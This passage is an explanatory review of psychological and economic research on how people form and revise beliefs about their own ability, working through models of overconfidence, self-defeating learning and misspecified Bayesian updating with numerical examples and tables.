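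Swann and colleagues measured what people want to hear, not what they come to believe. They cite other studies in which people remembered confirming feedback better, thought it more accurate and were more likely to attribute it to their own character. Most of this is hard to distinguish from unbiased learning with a strong prior. Someone who is already sure that she can't play tennis should suspect that a compliment on her tennis is mere politeness. But an unbiased person has no reason to prefer hearing what she already knows, so people's choice of questions is better evidence for a separate motive than their ratings of accuracy are.

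### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested whether a self-belief survives when the evidence for it is removed. (Lee Ross is not the Ross who wrote the review with Miller.) They gave 60 schoolgirls, and then 144 female undergraduates, the unfamiliar task of telling genuine suicide notes from fictitious ones, and told them that they had done well or badly. They then revealed that they had chosen the scores at random in advance, and asked the participants to rate their abilities. Those who had heard that they did well still rated themselves higher than those who had heard that they did badly. A longer explanation, which covered how beliefs can survive the loss of their evidence, reduced this difference more.

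Later research has found much the same. *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus's 2021 review of this work, reports that standard explanations at the end of an experiment generally fail to undo its effects completely. McFarland and colleagues (2007) had more success when they described how the false feedback was produced, as did Miketta and Friese (2019) when they held longer, more personal conversations. In her dissertation, Stefanie Miketta found that the effects of threatening false feedback lasted a day or more after researchers had explained that it was false, and a pooled analysis of her own experiments confirmed this.

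A wish to look good can't easily explain these results, because it would have given people who were told they did badly a reason to drop that belief once they learned that the score meant nothing. Ross and colleagues also had observers watch the task and overhear the explanation, and the observers kept their impressions of the participants too, though their own abilities weren't in question. Beliefs unrelated to self-image also persist. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two invented case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either good or bad firefighters. People still believed in the connection after they learned that the cases were fictitious.

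One likely reason that beliefs about oneself outlast discredited evidence is that people think up explanations for the evidence and keep them after it is withdrawn. Suppose a participant thinks she is as likely to be good at the task as bad at it, which is odds of 1 to 1. A high score is four times as likely if she is good, so it raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. She wonders why she did well and recalls several times when she read people correctly, which doubles the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. The researcher then tells her that the score was random, and she removes its effect completely. Her odds fall to 2 to 1, so she is still 67% sure that she is good. Her memories are real, but she looked only for ones that fitted the score. After a low score, she would have looked for misjudgements instead and ended up 33% sure.

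This experiment mainly shows how easily self-beliefs can change, although it is often taken as evidence that they resist change. People who received a single low score on an unfamiliar task believed it, and kept believing it even when they had a very good reason not to. The participants had no settled opinion of their skill at judging suicide notes, so a manager with twenty years' experience might not accept bad news as readily. The experiment shows that a new self-belief, flattering or not, can outlast its evidence, but it provides little evidence about how people defend an old one.

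### What each view predicts for underconfident people

Now take a manager who is better at her job than she thinks, and whose projects keep turning out better than she expected.

| View | How she explains the successes | What happens to her low self-belief |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to think well of herself | Mostly by her own ability | It rises readily |
| She expects little of herself | Mostly by the team or luck | It rises slowly, as evidence builds up |
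| She wants to confirm what she believes | Mostly by the team or luck | It stays low, especially if she is sure of it |
| Her self-belief is fixed | By the team or luck | It never changes |

The second row needs a qualification, because a low expectation only slows her down if she is otherwise unbiased. In the earlier example, she was much surer of herself than of the team. With those numbers, endless results averaging 4 above expectation would raise her estimate of her own ability by 0.8 and her estimate of the team by 3.2. She would have to change teams several times to learn the rest.

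According to Shepperd and colleagues, people with negative views of themselves generally have a weaker self-serving bias, not a reversed one. If they only wanted to confirm their low opinion of themselves, they should blame themselves for failures and put successes down to luck, whereas if they only wanted to feel good, their bias should be as large as anyone's. The weaker bias would fit either a mixture of these motives or a wish to look good combined with low expectations. People with negative self-views also feel as bad as everyone else when they get the unflattering feedback they asked for, according to research that Swann and colleagues cite.

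These studies are an imperfect test because people with low self-esteem need not be underconfident. In a preliminary survey of 486 students, Swann and colleagues found that even those in the bottom tenth for self-esteem rated themselves above average on most of the five attributes. Some of them probably overestimated their abilities. To study underconfidence, researchers need to measure people's abilities and compare them with what people believe about their own abilities.

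The distinction matters for the model with a fixed self-belief because Heidhues and colleagues also apply that model to underconfident people. Their underconfident person never raises his opinion of himself and attributes his unexpectedly good results to the external cause. They justify the fixed self-belief psychologically by arguing that people are extremely reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves, but this doesn't explain why an underconfident person would refuse to raise his. Explaining that requires something like self-verification.

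Swann's experiment suggests another way a low self-belief could last. Given a free choice, 55% of participants ranked their worst attribute last among the things they wanted to hear about. Someone who wrongly thinks she is bad at something may avoid hearing about it and so never learn that she is wrong.

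## A model in which the belief about one's own ability never changes

Heidhues and colleagues assume that people never revise their opinion of themselves. None of the psychological accounts shows this, but they make the assumption to study how a fixed self-belief affects a person's other beliefs. The manager, who is certain that she is more able than she is, ends up blaming her team for all of a lasting shortfall, but her results stay the same as long as she does nothing about it. When Heidhues and colleagues give her a decision to make, such as how much work to delegate, her opinion of the team changes what she does, which changes her results.

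### The assumptions and their defence

In each period of the model, a person chooses an action and then sees an output. The output depends on his action, his ability, random noise and the fundamental, an unknown external cause he is trying to learn about, such as the quality of his team. His ability and the fundamental never change, and output rises with both. The best action also rises with the fundamental. For example, a manager should delegate more to a better team, and a student should work harder if hard work pays off more. For their main results, Heidhues and colleagues also assume that the best action does not rise with the person's own ability. Delegation fits this assumption because a more able manager should keep more of the work.

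The person starts with an accurate prior about the fundamental, applies Bayes' rule to every result, and in each period takes the action he expects to produce the most. His only mistake is to be certain that his ability is higher than it is. Economists call this a misspecified model because it assigns zero probability to the truth, so no amount of evidence can lead him to it.

Heidhues and colleagues justify the fixed self-belief by its convenience and by the reluctance that Baumeister and colleagues describe. Their more careful defence is that it stands in for whatever forces outside the model keep self-beliefs too high. To support their point that experience does not cure overconfidence, they cite research on chief executives, who are often overconfident despite getting plenty of feedback.

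A fixed belief can stand in for the forces that keep people from revising it only if those forces would lead to the same behaviour, which Heidhues and colleagues test in one case. They take the mistaken belief as given, as do most papers on people with misspecified models, according to *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025).

The mistake need not involve vanity either. Heidhues and colleagues point out that a person could be just as stubbornly optimistic about his country, organisation or a policy. A minister who overestimates how far the right policy can cut crime would reason the same way as the manager.

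### Where beliefs come to rest

Heidhues and colleagues work out where such a person's beliefs end up by adapting an idea from Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. In one of that paper's examples, a worker thinks she pays the same tax rate on all her income, when the rate actually varies with income. No single rate fits her tax bills exactly, so she settles on the one that fits best. But that rate depends on how much she chooses to earn, which in turn depends on the rate she believes she pays.

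In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a person's behaviour is the best available given her belief, and her belief is the one that best fits the results of that behaviour, out of all the beliefs she considers possible. Esponda and Pouzo measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of each result's true probability divided by the probability the belief gives it. The divergence is zero if the belief gets every probability right, and higher for worse beliefs. The "Berk" in the name refers to a 1966 theorem that a Bayesian whose model excludes the truth ends up at the best-fitting beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo's main result is that if people's behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium, but they do not show that it always settles down.

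The condition becomes simple in the model of Heidhues and colleagues. For any action, some value of the fundamental would lead the person to expect exactly the average output he gets, and that value fits best. They therefore call a belief about the fundamental stable if it leads him to an action whose average output matches what he expected. If he firmly believes anything else, his results differ on average from what he expects, and he gradually changes his mind.

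### A manager who delegates less and less

Suppose that a manager's output follows the rule

output = a + φ − 0.5|e − φ| + noise.

Here *a* is her ability, φ (phi) is the quality of her team, and *e* is how much she delegates. The third term is a penalty of half a unit of output for every unit by which her delegation misses the level that suits the team. Her true ability and the team's true quality are both set to 0, so a negative value for either means one below the true level. Her best choice is to delegate 0, which produces 0 on average. She sees her output but not the penalty. Heidhues and colleagues use a similar formula with a smoothly curved penalty, which their theorems require, but a straight-line penalty makes the arithmetic easier.

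She is certain that her ability is 1, and her initial estimate of the team is correct. Suppose first that her company fixes delegation at 0. She expects an average output of 1 but gets 0. Because her belief about her ability can't change, she lowers her estimate of the team until it explains the results, which happens at −2/3. She then expects an output of 1 − 0.67, minus a penalty of 0.33 for delegating more than such a weak team can handle, which equals 0.

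This mistake does her no harm. She now predicts her output correctly, so she would also make the right choice between this project and another whose value she knew. Heidhues and colleagues remark that if she enjoys thinking well of herself, she can keep doing so without being worse off.

Now suppose she chooses how much to delegate. To make the steps easy to see, assume that she changes the level only occasionally, and that she keeps each level so much longer than the last that the noise averages out and the latest results outweigh the earlier ones.

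| Round | Delegation | Output she expects | Output she gets | New estimate of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1.11 |
| 3 | −1.11 | −0.11 | −0.56 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −1.41 | −0.41 | −0.70 | −1.60 |
| In the limit | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each time she cuts delegation, she expects the new level to suit the team. Instead, her output falls, because her initial opinion of the team was right and she is now giving it too little to do. She reads the new disappointment as further evidence against the team. Her delegation settles at −2, where she loses 1 unit per period compared with delegating 0. Heidhues and colleagues call this kind of learning self-defeating, because acting on what she has inferred pushes her beliefs further from the truth.

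The limit is −2 because lowering her estimate of the team by 1 unit closes only half a unit of the gap between her expectations and her results. At the start, her expectations are 1 unit above her results. Lowering her estimate by 1 unit lowers her expectations by 1, but once she acts on the new estimate, it also lowers her output by 0.5. She therefore has to lower her estimate by 2 units to close the whole gap.

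Heidhues and colleagues prove the result for any output function that meets their assumptions. If the person's first action is at or above the best one, or only slightly below it, he ends up with a worse opinion of the fundamental when he can change his action than when he can't.

The size of the damage depends on the output function. In another of their examples, a student's results equal the sum of his ability and effort, multiplied by the return to effort, minus the cost of the effort. Suppose his true ability and the true return are both 1, he believes his ability is 2, and effort costs half its square. He should choose an effort of 1, which yields 1.5. If he had to keep his effort at 1, he would come to believe the return was 0.67. If he can adjust it, he ends up believing the return is 0.62, lowers his effort to 0.62, and gets about 1.43. He is still worse off for having learned, but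 only by about 5%.

Heidhues and colleagues mention the "set-up-to-fail syndrome", described by the management researchers Manzoni and Barsoux, as a real-world example of the spiral. A subordinate disappoints, the manager tightens control and hands out duller tasks, the subordinate loses heart, and performance drops again. Heidhues and colleagues call this evidence casual. Such cases don't show that overconfidence is the cause, because a manager with an accurate opinion of herself could start the same spiral if she misjudged how people respond to close control.

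### Why underconfidence does less harm

Now suppose that the manager is certain that her ability is −1, although it is really 0. In the first round she delegates 0, expects an output of −1 and gets 0. She concludes that the team's quality is 2 and delegates 2, which is far too much, and her output falls to −1. She had expected 1, so she lowers her estimate of the team's quality to 2/3. She then delegates 2/3 and gets −1/3, as she expected, so she keeps delegating that amount. She loses 1/3 per period, a third of what the overconfident manager loses.

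Both managers produce less when they act on a wrong opinion of the team, but the lost output affects their beliefs differently. When the underconfident manager raises her estimate of the team by 1 unit, her expected output rises by 1 and her actual output falls by 0.5, which closes 1.5 units of the gap between them. She therefore needs to raise her estimate by only 2/3 of a unit to close a gap of 1 unit. The lost output keeps her estimate closer to the truth, whereas it leads the overconfident manager to blame the team even more.

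For output functions of this form, Heidhues and colleagues prove that an underconfident person's loss is always smaller than the amount by which he underrates himself, while an overconfident person's loss can be any multiple of the amount by which he overrates himself. This difference helps the model because the psychological argument for it does not cover underconfident people, and its predictions about them are mild.

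### When the stakes are higher

Raising the loss from delegating the wrong amount from 0.5 to 0.9 per unit makes the overconfident manager's view of the team less accurate, even though more depends on it. She ends up believing that the team's quality is −10, because each unit of pessimism lowers the output she expects by 1 and her actual output by 0.9, which closes the gap between them by only 0.1.

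| Penalty per unit | Overconfident: estimate of team | Overconfident: loss per period | Underconfident: estimate of team | Underconfident: loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.11 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | −10 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Heidhues and colleagues prove that the overconfident person's belief always gets worse in this way when the penalty for a wrong action rises, if nothing else changes. They call this a surprising, testable prediction. The result depends on her being free to choose her action. If her company fixed delegation at 0, a penalty of 0.9 would leave her with an estimate of −0.53, closer to the truth than the −0.67 she reaches with a penalty of 0.5.

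The manager's estimate gets close to −10 only after many rounds. With a penalty of 0.9, each round closes about 5% of the remaining gap, so after ten rounds her estimate is about −4.2. The model also leaves out that people often try several options and compare them when a decision matters. Such a comparison would expose her mistake, so in practice higher stakes could have the opposite effect.

### Giving up too easily

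People usually associate overconfidence with persisting too long, and the model can produce that too. Suppose the manager, again with a penalty of 0.5, could drop the project for an alternative worth 0.5 per period. If she knew her ability was 0, she would never start the project. Because she is overconfident, she expects 1 and starts it, and she gives it up only after her first revision, when she expects 0.33.

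If the alternative is worth −0.5, a realistic manager should keep the project, which gives her 0. The overconfident manager keeps it at first too, but her expectations fall from 1 to 0.33, −0.11, −0.41 and −0.60, and she quits after the fourth revision. She abandons a good project because she overestimates her own ability. She blames her team for the disappointing results and comes to believe it is too weak for the project to be worth keeping, even with the ability she thinks she has. Heidhues and colleagues show more generally that if people start out fairly sure of the fundamental, overconfident people almost always quit such projects and realistic people almost never do.

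The alternative may also depend on ability, in which case she overrates it too. Heidhues and colleagues predict that she will move from one such task to the next, each time expecting a better team or a better market, and finally settle for something in which ability matters little. They had no direct evidence for this. They note that studies of overconfident chief executives mostly find that they pursue new things, such as mergers and innovations, rather than cling to old ones. That fits the prediction, but it also fits the simpler idea that overconfident people take more risks.

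They add that frequent moves could help explain why overconfidence lasts, because someone who is always in a new setting can keep learning mainly about the setting. This seems to conflict with Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's finding that regular changes of setting eventually remove overconfidence. Both can be true if overconfidence fades slowly but eventually disappears, since someone with only slight doubts about his ability may need hundreds of new teams to change his mind.

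### When the mistake does no harm

Some decisions depend only on the sum of the manager's ability and the team's. Suppose that she chooses her effort e, and that the best effort equals the group's total ability, a + φ. Her output is then a + φ − 0.5|e − (a + φ)|. She still believes that her own ability is 1, and she comes to believe that the team's quality is −1. These beliefs add up to the correct total, 0, so she puts in the right amount of effort.

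Heidhues and colleagues prove that a person with a wrong self-belief always ends up choosing the best action when ability and the fundamental affect output only through one combined quantity, such as this total. In a sense they define precisely, this is also the only case in which that always happens. The manager's data can't separate the two causes, which statisticians would normally regard as a problem. Here it protects her, because her error about the team can completely cancel her error about herself.

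The protection applies only to that decision. The manager is still wrong about the team by a full unit, and the mistake would start to harm her or her staff if she later had to choose how much to delegate or whom to promote.

Many decisions lie between these extremes. If the best action rises with the person's own ability, an overconfident person starts by doing too much. His first disappointments then make him do less, which improves his results. Whether he goes on to do too little depends on how strongly the best action responds to the fundamental relative to his ability. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that self-defeating learning occurs when the best action responds much less to ability than to the fundamental, or when it rises with one and falls with the other. They expect this to be common when someone adjusts a policy or a pay scheme to circumstances that have little to do with his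 own talents.

### Whether beliefs get there

Learning could stop at a stable belief, but showing that people reach one takes a separate argument. Berk's theorem does not apply directly, because it concerns an observer who has no influence on the data, while the manager's opinion of the team affects her delegation and so her next results. In some other models of people with wrong beliefs, such as one by Nyarko, beliefs cycle forever.

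Heidhues and colleagues prove that, with some limits on how strongly output can respond to each cause, beliefs and actions converge to the stable point with probability 1. They do this by finding which values of the fundamental the person eventually rules out. Suppose the manager's delegation stays between −5 and 0 in the long run. In the example with a penalty of 0.5, the results of any delegation in that range fit an estimate of the team between −2 and −0.67, so she eventually rules out all other estimates. She then keeps her delegation between −2 and −0.67 too, and results from this narrower range fit only estimates between −2 and −1.11. Repeating the argument rules out every estimate except −2.

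The argument works because a better fundamental always raises both output and the best action. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) attributes the proof to this structure, and calls the few settings in which economists had proved convergence somewhat specialised. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack published another proof in 2021. According to *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025), they rewrote the person's changing estimate as a Robbins–Monro algorithm, a standard procedure that corrects an estimate in smaller and smaller steps in response to noisy errors.

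The main proof assumes that people care only about the current period. Someone who also cares about the future might accept a worse result now to learn more about the team, which could in principle lead her to better choices later. Heidhues and colleagues show that it does not when output rises linearly with the fundamental, as in the example of the student. He then thinks each result gives him an estimate of the return to effort that is correct on average, whatever effort he chose. He therefore grows more certain, sees less reason to experiment, and ends up acting as if only the present mattered.

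Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, drops the straight-line condition and rewrites the model for a person who discounts future output at a constant rate. Greater overconfidence still leads to a lower action at the resting point. The same is true of the myopic manager, who would end up delegating −4 instead of −2 if she believed that her ability was 2 instead of 1. Ghosh compares resting points but does not show that a forward-looking person reaches one.

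### Whether she would notice

At the resting point, the manager gets the average output she expects. Heidhues and colleagues imagine her checking an endless record of results. She works out how much noise each result would contain if her beliefs were right, and compares the pattern of this noise with the one she knows it should have. The two match, so even this check gives her no reason to doubt her ability.

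She passes because she has stopped trying other levels of delegation. Suppose her company made her go back to delegating 0 for a few months. She believes her ability is 1 and the team's quality is −2, so she would expect an output of 1 − 2 − 1, or −2, but she would get 0. No opinion of the team could explain both this result and her usual ones, since results at a delegation of 0 point to a team quality of −0.67 and results at −2 point to −2. Her early results contain the same contradiction, but they make up a shrinking share of her record. Heidhues and colleagues can't say whether she would also pass a stricter test that took account of how quickly beliefs ought to settle, though they doubt that many people would run one.

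The fixed self-belief therefore matters most in the long run and when circumstances force her to vary what she does. A real manager who saw her output jump when she delegated more might conclude that she had underestimated the team and overestimated herself, but the manager in the model can never conclude that she overestimated herself.

### Doing without the fixed self-belief

Heidhues and colleagues test their claim that the assumption of a fixed belief can stand in for other forces by replacing it with a specific force. The person is now unsure of his ability and learns about it from output and from a second, more subjective signal, which measures how much he contributed compared with everything else. Without knowing it, he always sees his contribution as larger than it is by the same amount. As evidence that people do this, they cite spouses whose reported shares of the housework add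 up to more than 100%. They assume he sees output without bias because it is harder to misjudge.

In the manager's case, output is her ability plus everything else, and her relative contribution is her ability minus everything else. The average of the two is therefore her ability. Suppose she overrates her relative contribution by 2. The average is then too high by 1, and she comes to believe that her ability is 1 rather than 0. From there she reasons as before, and her estimate of the team ends at −2. When she delegates −2, her output is −1 and her true relative contribution is 1, which she sees as 3. The average of −1 and 3 is 1, which matches her belief about her ability.

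Her final beliefs are exactly those of the manager with the fixed self-belief, which supports the stand-in argument for the long run. But if a colleague convinced the second manager that she had been overrating her contribution, she would correct her opinion of herself and then of the team, while the first would ignore him. The final beliefs also match only if the second manager's bias stays the same size however much evidence she sees. If clear records of who did what reduced it, her self-belief would fall.

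Other economists have since shown that a wrong self-belief can last without any bias. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a firm that learns from its sales how much it would sell without advertising and how much each unit of advertising adds. Sales without advertising correspond to ability, and the effect of advertising corresponds to the fundamental. The firm is uncertain about both, applies Bayes' rule correctly, and does not rule out the true values.

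Suppose that the true baseline and the true return on advertising are both 10, and that the best amount to spend equals the return. A firm that believes the baseline is 19 and the return is 9 will spend 9. It expects sales of 19 + 81 = 100, and it gets 10 + 90 = 100. It could find the mistake only by varying its spending, but its spending settles as its estimates do, so it stops producing the evidence it needs. Kaji and colleagues prove that for almost all true values such a firm never learns the real return. A firm that starts out nearly certain of a wrong belief like this one will very probably stay close to it. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, extend these results to firms that value experiments for what they can learn from them, unless the firms are infinitely patient.

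Unbiased learners can also stay wrong about themselves, which weakens the argument that experienced people's overconfidence requires a misspecified model. But this gives no strong reason to expect them to overrate rather than underrate themselves. Kaji and colleagues simulated 2,000 firms that began with the same beliefs, correct on average, and differed only in luck. After 5,000 periods, 56% overrated their baseline and 44% underrated it. Their results also apply only to a stable setting where a firm learns only from the results of its own choices. Outside that setting, a competitor's results or a compulsory trial could show a firm that its beliefs are wrong.

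Once people can doubt themselves, they may also reach unflattering conclusions. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) considers a worker who has two possible explanations for a career that has gone nowhere. Either she has no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or she has some ability and her circumstances cancel it out exactly. Both explanations fit her record equally well. Jin proves that a Bayesian who begins with an open mind about both ends up blaming herself, because the first explanation needs only one quantity to have an exact value and the second needs two.

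## Models in which people do revise their self-beliefs

People who can doubt their own ability may still end up overrating it. Economists have explained this using different ideas from psychology. Some models start from the habit of taking credit for success, some only from the high expectations that people begin with, and others from the wish to think well of oneself. In all of them people change their minds about their own ability, so the models make predictions that a fixed self-belief rules out.

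### Counting successes for more than failures

Daniel and colleagues build on self-serving attribution, which they illustrate with a phrase from the psychologists Langer and Roth: "Heads I win, tails it's chance". The investor in Daniel and colleagues' model studies a company, forms a private estimate of what its shares are worth, and trades on it. Public news about the company then arrives bit by bit. He judges his skill by the precision of his private estimate, which is one divided by the variance of its error, and revises that judgement after each piece of news:

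- If the news and his own estimate lie on the same side of the average of earlier news, and his estimate is within two standard deviations of that average, he multiplies his precision by 1 + *a*.
- Otherwise he multiplies it by 1 − *b*, where *b* is smaller than *a*.

In their simulation *a* is 0.75 and *b* is 0.1. An investor who starts with a precision of 1 and hears one confirming and one disconfirming piece of news ends at 1.75 × 0.9, or about 1.58. He would need to hear more than five disconfirming pieces of news to cancel the effect of one confirming piece. Since public news will often agree with a poor estimate by chance, his confidence tends to rise at first even if he has no special skill.

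The investor's confidence eventually falls. Daniel and colleagues ran the simulation 50,000 times with an investor whose initial view of his precision was correct. When his estimate was 1 too high, the share price jumped to 0.5 above its true value, which was a reasonable response to what he knew. The gap widened to about 0.74 by the sixteenth period as his confidence grew, then shrank towards zero. The average of the public news becomes more accurate as news accumulates. With these numbers, his estimate lies more than two standard deviations from that average after about thirty pieces of news, and from then on any news lowers his confidence.

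Daniel and colleagues wanted to explain why share prices that have risen for some months tend to keep rising, a pattern called momentum, and then reverse over several years. Their explanation predicts weaker momentum in countries with less self-serving attribution. They point to Japan, where researchers had found little momentum and a review of 23 studies had found essentially no self-enhancing attribution. This evidence is suggestive, but Japanese markets differ from American ones in many other ways.

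They describe the updating rule as ad hoc, though they report that several similar rules give roughly the same results. The rule needs less support from psychological evidence than a fixed self-belief does, because the investor may blame himself for failure as long as he takes more credit for success. Miller and Ross found more evidence that people take credit for success than that they refuse blame for failure.

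In *Learning to be Overconfident*, Gervais and Odean (2001) model a trader who starts out not knowing his own ability and infers it from his successes and failures, taking too much credit for the successes. His expected overconfidence grows early in his career, then shrinks as he learns his true ability from experience.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose skilled traders succeed 70% of the time and unskilled ones 50%. A success should multiply a trader's odds of being skilled by 1.4 (0.7/0.5), and a failure should multiply them by 0.6 (0.3/0.5). A biased trader multiplies the odds by 1.6 after a success but updates correctly after a failure. Both traders in the table are unskilled, succeed exactly half the time, and start out thinking there is a 50% chance that they are skilled.

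| Trades so far | Unbiased trader's belief that he is skilled | Biased trader's belief that he is skilled | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 29% | 45% | 15 |
| 20 | 15% | 40% | 25 |
| 40 | 3% | 31% | 28 |
| 100 | 0% | 11% | 11 |
| 200 | 0% | 2% | 2 |

The biased trader needs time to become overconfident and more time to recover, so overconfidence peaks after traders gain some experience but before they become veterans. He recovers only because his bias is mild. If he multiplied the odds he assigns to being skilled by 1.7 after each success, a success and a failure together would multiply them by 1.02, and with enough experience he would become certain of a skill he doesn't have.

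People with this bias may not see their reasoning as vain. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2024) links biased updating rules to incorrect models of how the evidence is generated. For example, the trader's odds in the table move exactly as they would if he applied Bayes' rule correctly but thought that skilled traders succeed 64% of the time and unskilled ones 40%. He underestimates how often both kinds succeed, so he treats his own successes as stronger evidence of skill than they are. A beginner who doesn't realise how easy it is to make money in a rising market would make the same mistake.

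People can also misjudge themselves by counting the wrong results. *Disposed to be Overconfident* (Gödker, Odean and Smeets, 2025) connects overconfidence with selective memory and with the disposition effect, the habit of selling investments that have risen while keeping those that have fallen. Suppose an investor buys ten shares, of which five rise and five fall, and she sells four of the risers and one of the fallers. If she judges herself by the shares she has sold, she has been right four times out of five, although she was right about only five of the ten she bought. The paper outlines a model in which this kind of learning leads to overconfidence, more trading and lower profits. The investor could correct her self-belief by also counting the shares she still holds.

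### Correct updating from a wrong starting point

The people in Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's model weigh all their evidence correctly, but some of them start out overconfident. Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.9 if the manager is able and her environment is good, 0.5 if only one of these is true, and 0.1 if neither is. Half of all environments are good. One manager is 90% sure she is able, and another is 50% sure.

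If the project fails, the confident manager applies Bayes' rule to four possibilities, multiplying the prior probability of each by its probability of failure:

- able, in a good environment: 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045
- able, in a bad environment: 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225
- not able, in a good environment: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025
- not able, in a bad environment: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

The total is 0.34. The two possibilities in which she is able add up to 0.27, so she is now 79% sure of her ability (0.27/0.34). The same method gives the other figures in the table.

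| | Confident manager: able | Confident manager: good environment | Unsure manager: able | Unsure manager: good environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After a failure | 79% | 21% | 30% | 30% |
| After a success | 95% | 65% | 70% | 70% |

The confident manager blames the environment more for a failure than the unsure one does, and gives it less credit for a success. If asked to explain her results, she would probably credit her ability for the success and blame the environment for the failure, even though she has no wish to flatter herself.

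She still revises her self-belief correctly. A success multiplies her odds of being able by 2.33, and a failure divides them by 2.33. In percentage points, she loses more from a failure than she gains from a success because she started near the top of the scale. The investor in Daniel and colleagues' model gains more from a success than he loses from a failure, so a researcher can distinguish the two explanations by measuring self-beliefs before and after the result rather than asking people to explain it.

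Hestermann and Le Yaouanq propose another way to detect the pattern, which is to ask people to judge somebody else. If a colleague whom both managers think 50% likely to be able also failed in the same environment, the confident manager should judge the colleague less harshly, because she blames the environment more. The difference in this example is tiny. She would think the colleague 34% likely to be able, against 33% for the other manager, and an experiment would need many participants to find it. The direction of the difference still matters, because people who want to protect themselves have no obvious reason to excuse a colleague.

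News about the environment alone also changes what the managers think of themselves. If the confident manager learns after the failure that her environment was good all along, she can no longer blame it, and her confidence in her ability falls from 79% to 64%. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq suggest that this may be why successful role models sometimes discourage people. Someone who has done badly sees from the role model that success was possible, and thinks less of himself.

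### Leaving too soon and staying too long

Their main results concern people who can move to a new environment, such as another job, team or field of study. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose moving costs nothing and people care only about the next result. Consider two managers who have each had one success and one failure. One is 90% sure of her ability. She expects to succeed 58% of the time if she stays and 66% if she leaves, so she leaves. The other is only 30% sure of her ability, expects less of a new environment, and stays.

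Overconfident people therefore move too often. Suppose the manager who is 90% sure she is able is not, and her environment is good. Her 50% success rate there is the best she can achieve. However long she stays, she thinks it more likely that she is an able person in a bad environment, and she expects to succeed 66% of the time elsewhere. If she moves, she will actually succeed 30% of the time on average.

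If she moves and lands in a bad environment, her success rate falls to 10%, and no able person would do so badly for long. She learns that she was wrong about herself, then looks for a good environment and stays there. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq prove that a person of low ability who has any doubt about her ability will, with probability 1, end up in a good environment, even if she cares about the future. She may never learn the exact truth about herself, but she loses enough of her overconfidence that it no longer affects her decisions.

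An underconfident person may never correct her self-belief. Suppose a manager is able but only 30% sure of it, and works in a bad environment where she succeeds half the time. She thinks the environment is probably good and expects to succeed only 42% of the time elsewhere, so she stays. She would actually succeed 70% of the time in an average new environment and 90% in a good one, but she never finds out, because her results match what she expects. An able person who starts out confident can get stuck in the same way if she has enough bad luck early on.

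Hestermann and Le Yaouanq think underconfidence does more lasting harm than overconfidence, whereas Heidhues and colleagues conclude the reverse for someone who stays in one setting and keeps adjusting his actions. If the overconfident person in Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's model were certain of his ability, he would never settle anywhere.

Hestermann and Le Yaouanq also suggest why researchers rarely find underconfident people in field data. People who doubt their ability to run a company don't become chief executives, so a study of chief executives misses them. This makes it hard to infer how common overconfidence is in the general population from people in demanding jobs.

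### Beliefs that people have reason to want

None of this explains why someone would prefer to overrate herself. In another group of models, a high self-belief is valuable because it is pleasant or helps people act.

Botond Kőszegi's *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice* (2006) assumes that people enjoy believing they are able. They apply Bayes' rule to what they learn but have some control over how much they learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a large group is able and that everyone starts out 50% sure of being able. A test gives a good result to 80% of able people and 20% of the others. Anyone who gets a good result is now 80% sure of being able and stops testing, because another result could weaken that pleasant belief. Those who get a bad result keep taking the test until their good results outnumber their bad ones.

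All the able people eventually reach that point, and so does a quarter of the rest. This leaves 62.5% of the group 80% sure that they are able, although only half the group is. Nobody has misread a test, and the average belief is still exactly 50%, because the remaining 37.5% have learned that they aren't able. Most people think they are probably good at the task simply because they stop taking tests once they like the results. In Ján Zábojník's *A model of rational bias in self-assessments* (2004), people similarly seek information when they think little of themselves and avoid it when they think well of themselves.

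People in Kőszegi's model can't choose to believe something false, but *Optimal Expectations* (2005), by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, allows it. People in this model hold the beliefs that make them happiest overall, given both the pleasure of looking forward to good things and the harm from acting on a mistake. Suppose that overrating her ability by *x* gives a manager pleasure worth 0.2*x* and leads to bad decisions that cause a loss of 0.5*x*². The best amount of overconfidence for her is 0.2, which gives her pleasure worth 0.04 and a loss of 0.02. A little optimism nearly always makes people better off, because a slightly wrong decision does very little harm.

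If her decisions mattered five times as much, the best amount of overconfidence would fall to 0.04. Heidhues and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because a higher penalty for a wrong action leaves their overconfident manager with a worse opinion of her team and larger losses. Researchers can test this difference if they can tell whether higher stakes changed the manager's opinion of herself or only how hard she worked.

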